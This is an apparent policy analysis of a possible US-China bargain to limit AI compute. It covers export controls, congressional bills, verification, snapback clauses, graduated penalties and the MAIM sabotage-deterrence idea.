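Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published shortly before the September summit, contains the two most developed proposals for a next step. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote them. Both belong to a dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

Sisson and Jiang worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving the other government minutes to decide whether it is under attack. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons or to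 attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare networks. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that both countries mean the same degree of autonomy when they use the term.

Bessent's two descriptions of the November agreement show why a definition would help. A hotline may help less, since Chinese officials did not answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

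Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. They also would not lead directly to a limit on compute, because an inspector can count chips but can't see from outside whether a person approved an attack. They would mainly help a compute truce by giving the two governments practice in agreeing on definitions and reporting problems promptly.

### What Washington would have to promise

American officials say export controls are not up for negotiation with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. A compute truce would require them to change that position, because access to chips is the most valuable thing Washington could offer in return for Chinese limits.

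Washington could promise licences for a fixed quantity of chips or rented compute, a longer suspension of particular controls, or advance notice of new ones. Any such promise would be hard to make last, because BIS can change most of its rules without asking Congress. In 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 and allowed them again within four months. Esposito and Sergi argue that each reversal makes the United States less credible as a supplier and speeds China's move to its own chips.

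A treaty would be more durable, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. Even if all 56 Democrats in the new Senate supported it, at least 11 Republicans would have to join them. A later president could still withdraw, as Trump did from the INF Treaty. Congress could instead pass an ordinary law that permits the trade in chips for as long as China complies. This would take fewer votes, and a president who wanted to end the arrangement would have to determine that China had broken it or persuade Congress to repeal the law.

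Washington would also have to limit American laboratories. China would gain little from a promise that covered only exports, since American developers already own most of the world's chips. The United States has never capped developers' work, but in 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before BIS had finished the detailed reporting rules. A president could revoke a cap based on a similar order just as quickly.

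### What Beijing would have to promise

China would first have to declare its large data centres, the chips in them and the output of its chip factories. Huawei and SMIC would have to open their records, and eventually their plants, to inspection. The declarations would have to include smuggled chips, probably under an amnesty. To curb future smuggling, China could require companies to register every imported AI chip and forbid data centres to use unregistered ones.

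Inspectors would need much better access than American officials have now. After equipment enters China, checks on how the buyer uses it require approval from the Chinese authorities and can take weeks, according to Esposito and Sergi. A buyer could move many chips in that time. The promise would also have to cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because otherwise they would respond to a limit inside China by moving training to Malaysia.

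Washington would probably insist on steady mineral exports as well. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced an effective end to China's mineral controls, but by May 2026 an analyst quoted by S&P Global (2026) thought China would keep its licensing system. In September the White House was still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels".

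At the September summit, China also agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of coal from the United States in each of 2027 and 2028. This promise is much better written than the one on rare earths, because customs officers on both sides can check the tonnage, while nobody can say what an appropriate level of rare earths is. A promise on minerals would need a tonnage for each metal, a delivery date and a time limit for issuing licences.

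### Putting the steps in order

Neither government would want to deliver everything first. The schedule below illustrates how the staged approach of Scher and colleagues could apply to a bargain over chips and minerals. Neither government has proposed anything like it.

| Stage | Washington | Beijing | If the other side stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Declares large data centres and training runs, and gives notice of new chip controls | Declares large data centres, training runs and chip output, and sets tonnages for mineral exports | Stop reporting |
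| Trial inspections | Admits inspectors to one site and licenses some rented compute | Admits inspectors to one site and delivers the agreed minerals | Cut off the rented chips or hold back minerals |
| Limit on training | Caps training runs by law and extends the rental licences | Accepts the same cap and lets inspectors count chips, including smuggled ones | Resume training |
| Limit on stocks | Caps American stocks and licenses an agreed number of chips for China | Caps Chinese stocks and opens its chip factories to inspectors | Stop deliveries, though delivered chips remain |

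Each side starts with the concessions it can most easily take back, so rented compute comes early and shipped chips come last. Inspections begin in both countries at the same time because neither side can take back what inspectors have learned.

Carrying out a promise in stages limits how much the side that goes first can lose. Suppose Washington agreed to sell China 500,000 H200s in return for minerals. If it shipped them all at once and the minerals stopped, it would lose everything it was owed. If it shipped ten equal batches and waited for minerals after each one, it would lose a tenth. But one batch of 50,000 has about the computing power of 50,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in six days at 40 per cent of peak. A batch that seems small in trade talks can therefore be large relative to a limit on training, which is another reason to begin with rental.

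The last step is a problem if Washington has already delivered every chip it promised, because it then has nothing left to withhold when Beijing is due to open SMIC's factories. Both sides would need to keep receiving benefits that depend on their compliance, such as annual chip licences and monthly mineral shipments.

### Congress and the American half of the bargain

Congress is moving to make chip controls harder to ease. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval leaders needed to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. None of the three is law yet, because Congress still has to pass the package and send it to Trump.

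The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. The White House added provisions on overseas data centres, but the administration had not endorsed any of the three bills by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If the ban began around the new year and lasted the minimum 18 months, it would end in mid-2028. Trump could therefore still sell Blackwell chips in two or three years, as he has suggested, but he could not offer them in a bargain next month.

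The MATCH Act gives American officials a period to negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, then directs the administration to impose controls on foreign companies. An earlier text would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators have softened it so that they would need American permission instead. Chinese officials could still see the act as a reason to end the truce.

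The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that writing the controls into law would stop a future president from trading them away. This would make a threat to keep chips from China more credible but any promise to supply them less so, and a bargain needs both. Congress could partly fix this by letting the president waive a control each year after certifying that China had complied with a compute limit. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 worked similarly. It denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration but allowed annual waivers, and presidents of both parties renewed China's waiver every year from 1980 until it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

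Without a waiver, a mistake could last a long time. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) opposes adding the three bills and cites the 1998 law that tightened controls on satellite exports. American manufacturers complained for years that the law drove customers to European rivals, but Congress did not give the president the power to relax the controls until January 2013.

The midterm elections of 3 November have made Trump's promises less valuable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress takes office on 3 January, a week before the trade truce expires. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that Trump has less room to deliver what he promised, and that Chinese officials watching the quarrels in his cabinet don't know whom they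 can talk to.

The election is only part of the obstacle, since members of both parties support tighter controls. The Republican-controlled House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 in January 2026. A president who wanted to relax the controls would have faced resistance whichever party held the majority.

### Chinese industrial policy

Beijing faces fewer formal obstacles to an agreement than Washington does. The Communist Party controls the legislature, so opposition legislators could not block one. The foreign ministry's arms-control department is already formally responsible for AI, while Washington divides the subject among several agencies. But outsiders would find it harder to check whether China was keeping its promises, because it has no opposition party or independent press to expose officials who ignore them, so enforcement would depend more on inspectors.

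The larger difficulty is that the agreement would conflict with policies Xi has promoted for years. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and Esposito and Sergi describe China's push for self-reliance in strategic technologies. Companies, provincial governments and ministries have invested on that basis. A limit on chip output would require them to stop just as Huawei begins to recover from its shortage of memory.

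American controls have strengthened China's policy of making its own chips. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was many years behind. Trump said that if the United States refused to sell older chips, the Chinese would "make them themselves".

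If they are right, American chips are a weak incentive for Chinese restraint, and Beijing would want something it cannot make at home. It might value a binding promise that Washington will not add new controls, or permission to keep buying and servicing ASML's machines. Either would be harder to get through Congress than a few more H200 licences.

### Why other countries would have to take part

An agreement between only the United States and China would leave out much of the supply chain. TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory are in South Korea, and the equipment makers ASML and Tokyo Electron are in the Netherlands and Japan. If inspectors counted chips in the United States and China but not in Taiwan, they could not tell how many had gone missing after leaving the factory. And if China broke the agreement, an American embargo would achieve little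 while Dutch and Japanese companies kept supplying the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

The Dutch have strong commercial reasons to keep supplying China. Their sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled between 2022 and 2023 and doubled again the following year, according to Esposito and Sergi, while Washington was tightening its own rules. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China.

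Countries that host rented chips, such as Malaysia and Singapore, would have to identify the customers of their data centres and admit inspectors. In return they could ask for guaranteed access to chips, which American licensing now makes uncertain. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions if that fails. They estimate that a bilateral halt without global enforcement would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

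The West has coordinated export controls before. CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It kept common lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc or China without permission, and any member could veto an exception. CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors of its own, and members enforced its lists through national law.

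The export-control committee CoCom lasted more than four decades, but its controls were never tight. Members applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union until Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the trade. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sale became public only in 1987, and Congress responded with sanctions on both companies. CoCom closed in 1994, and members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot veto each other's exports.

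CoCom worked as well as it did because its members feared the Soviet Union and relied on American protection. The Netherlands and Japan still rely on that protection, but they don't see China as the same kind of enemy, and they have more trade to lose. Under a compute truce, they would also have to relax controls when China complied and restore them when it cheated, which CoCom never required. The Dutch government would need to provide for this in Dutch law beforehand. Otherwise the United States could announce a penalty and then spend a year persuading the Dutch to apply it.

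### Snapback

A snapback clause restores suspended restrictions automatically when a party breaks its promise. The best-known example comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious violation, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and the sanctions would then return. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

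Britain, France and Germany used the snapback clause in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise their return. The clause worked as written, but a penalty that many countries must apply can be legally restored and still be weak if some of them refuse to apply it.

Snapback would suit a chip agreement in some respects, because Washington could suspend rental licences and chip exports, and Beijing could suspend mineral licences, without negotiating a new penalty each time. The Affiliates Rule already has a simple version, since it will return in January unless BIS acts, but the trigger is a date rather than a violation. The parties to an agreement would have to decide who may trigger the clause. If either government can do so alone, it can use a minor dispute as a pretext to leave, but if both must agree, the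 violator can block the penalty.

A violator could also finish a large training run before a complaint is resolved. During a 30-day review like the one in the Iran agreement, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The parties might do better to suspend benefits as soon as a complaint is made and restore them if it proves unfounded. This works well for rented compute, because the provider can give a customer who wrongly loses a month of compute an extra month later.

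### Graduated penalties and withdrawal

Most violations would probably be small, such as a late declaration or a few hundred missing chips, and ending the agreement over one of them would be foolish. With a scale of penalties, the other side could respond in proportion, by demanding extra inspections for a late declaration, pausing deliveries over missing chips, or resuming its own training after a forbidden run.

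How heavy a penalty must be depends on the chance of detection. Let *G* be what a government gains from a violation that nobody notices, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance that inspectors catch it. If a government that is caught loses the gain and pays the penalty, cheating does not pay when

F > G × (1 − p) ÷ p

If the chance of detection is 90 per cent, a penalty worth a ninth of the gain is enough to deter a violation. At 50 per cent the penalty has to equal the gain, and at 10 per cent it has to be nine times the gain. Light penalties are therefore enough for declared data centres, where inspectors would notice most violations. Hidden sites small enough for satellites to miss require very heavy penalties, which are the hardest to believe because a government that threatened to stop all trade in chips and minerals would also be threatening its own companies.

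The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes sanctions and visa bans as means of enforcement. These could work well against a small country, because the United States and China would impose them together. If either of those two broke the agreement, however, the other would have no stronger authority to appeal to. The two governments would run the proposed executive council at first, so it could hardly condemn one of them. Each would have to act on its own evidence, which is one reason the draft protects each side's independent intelligence gathering.

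The last lawful response to a violation is withdrawal. Arms-control treaties usually let a party leave if its supreme interests are in danger, provided it gives notice. The INF Treaty required six months and New START three. The notice gives the other side time to prepare or to persuade the departing government to stay. Under a compute agreement, the chips would already be installed and running, and six months is about as long as the recent gap between American and Chinese models. A government could use the notice period to plan a training run that exceeded the limit, then start it on the day the limit ended. Keeping inspectors in place until then would at least show the other side how many chips that government had.

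### The threat of sabotage

States could also enforce restraint by attacking the projects they fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

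Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the danger that one state might use AI to gain permanent dominance, or lose control of the AI in the attempt. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would act before the project succeeded. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb them. A government that expects this will not try for dominance, because it would lose the project and gain nothing. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

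MAIM needs no treaty or trust, and it could deter violations that trade penalties are too weak to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that governments make it more stable by making clear which acts would provoke which response, building large data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough of their projects to avoid panic.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several ways. A missile launch is sudden and visible, but AI improves gradually, and it isn't obvious which training run will bring dominance. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, while one that acts early may attack an ordinary commercial project. Better algorithms make this problem worse, because a dangerous advance could come from a small team whose work satellites can't detect.

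Sabotage may also fail to achieve much. Developers can copy a model's weights to several sites within hours and restart a damaged training run from its last checkpoint. Destroying a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would remove less than 1 per cent of the American stock. The same attack would remove a larger share of China's smaller stock. The threat would therefore frighten the follower more than the leader, but stopping a leader from breaking away requires the reverse.

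Escalation is the most serious objection. Bombing a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war between nuclear powers, and the victim might not accept that the attack was limited to AI. A rival could doubt that any government would take that risk, and break its promise anyway. A threat of covert sabotage is more believable, but the sabotage itself is harder to interpret. A failed training run might be the work of an enemy or an ordinary fault, and engineers could take weeks to find out which.

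The threat of attack under MAIM would also interfere with verification, because an agreement needs each side to declare where its data centres are, and that declaration would also serve as a list of targets. Governments that feared attack would have reason to build underground, spread their chips across many sites and report as few as possible. A 100-megawatt campus is visible whether or not it is declared, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could point out, but smaller sites are not, and those are the ones inspectors most need declared.

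Scher and colleagues also include disruption of forbidden projects as a last resort, but as part of an agreement. A country would then know the threshold beforehand, inspectors could show that it was innocent, and the coalition would have tried sanctions first. This answers some of the doubts about red lines, but it helps less in the case that matters most to Washington and Beijing, in which the violator is one of the two governments leading the coalition.
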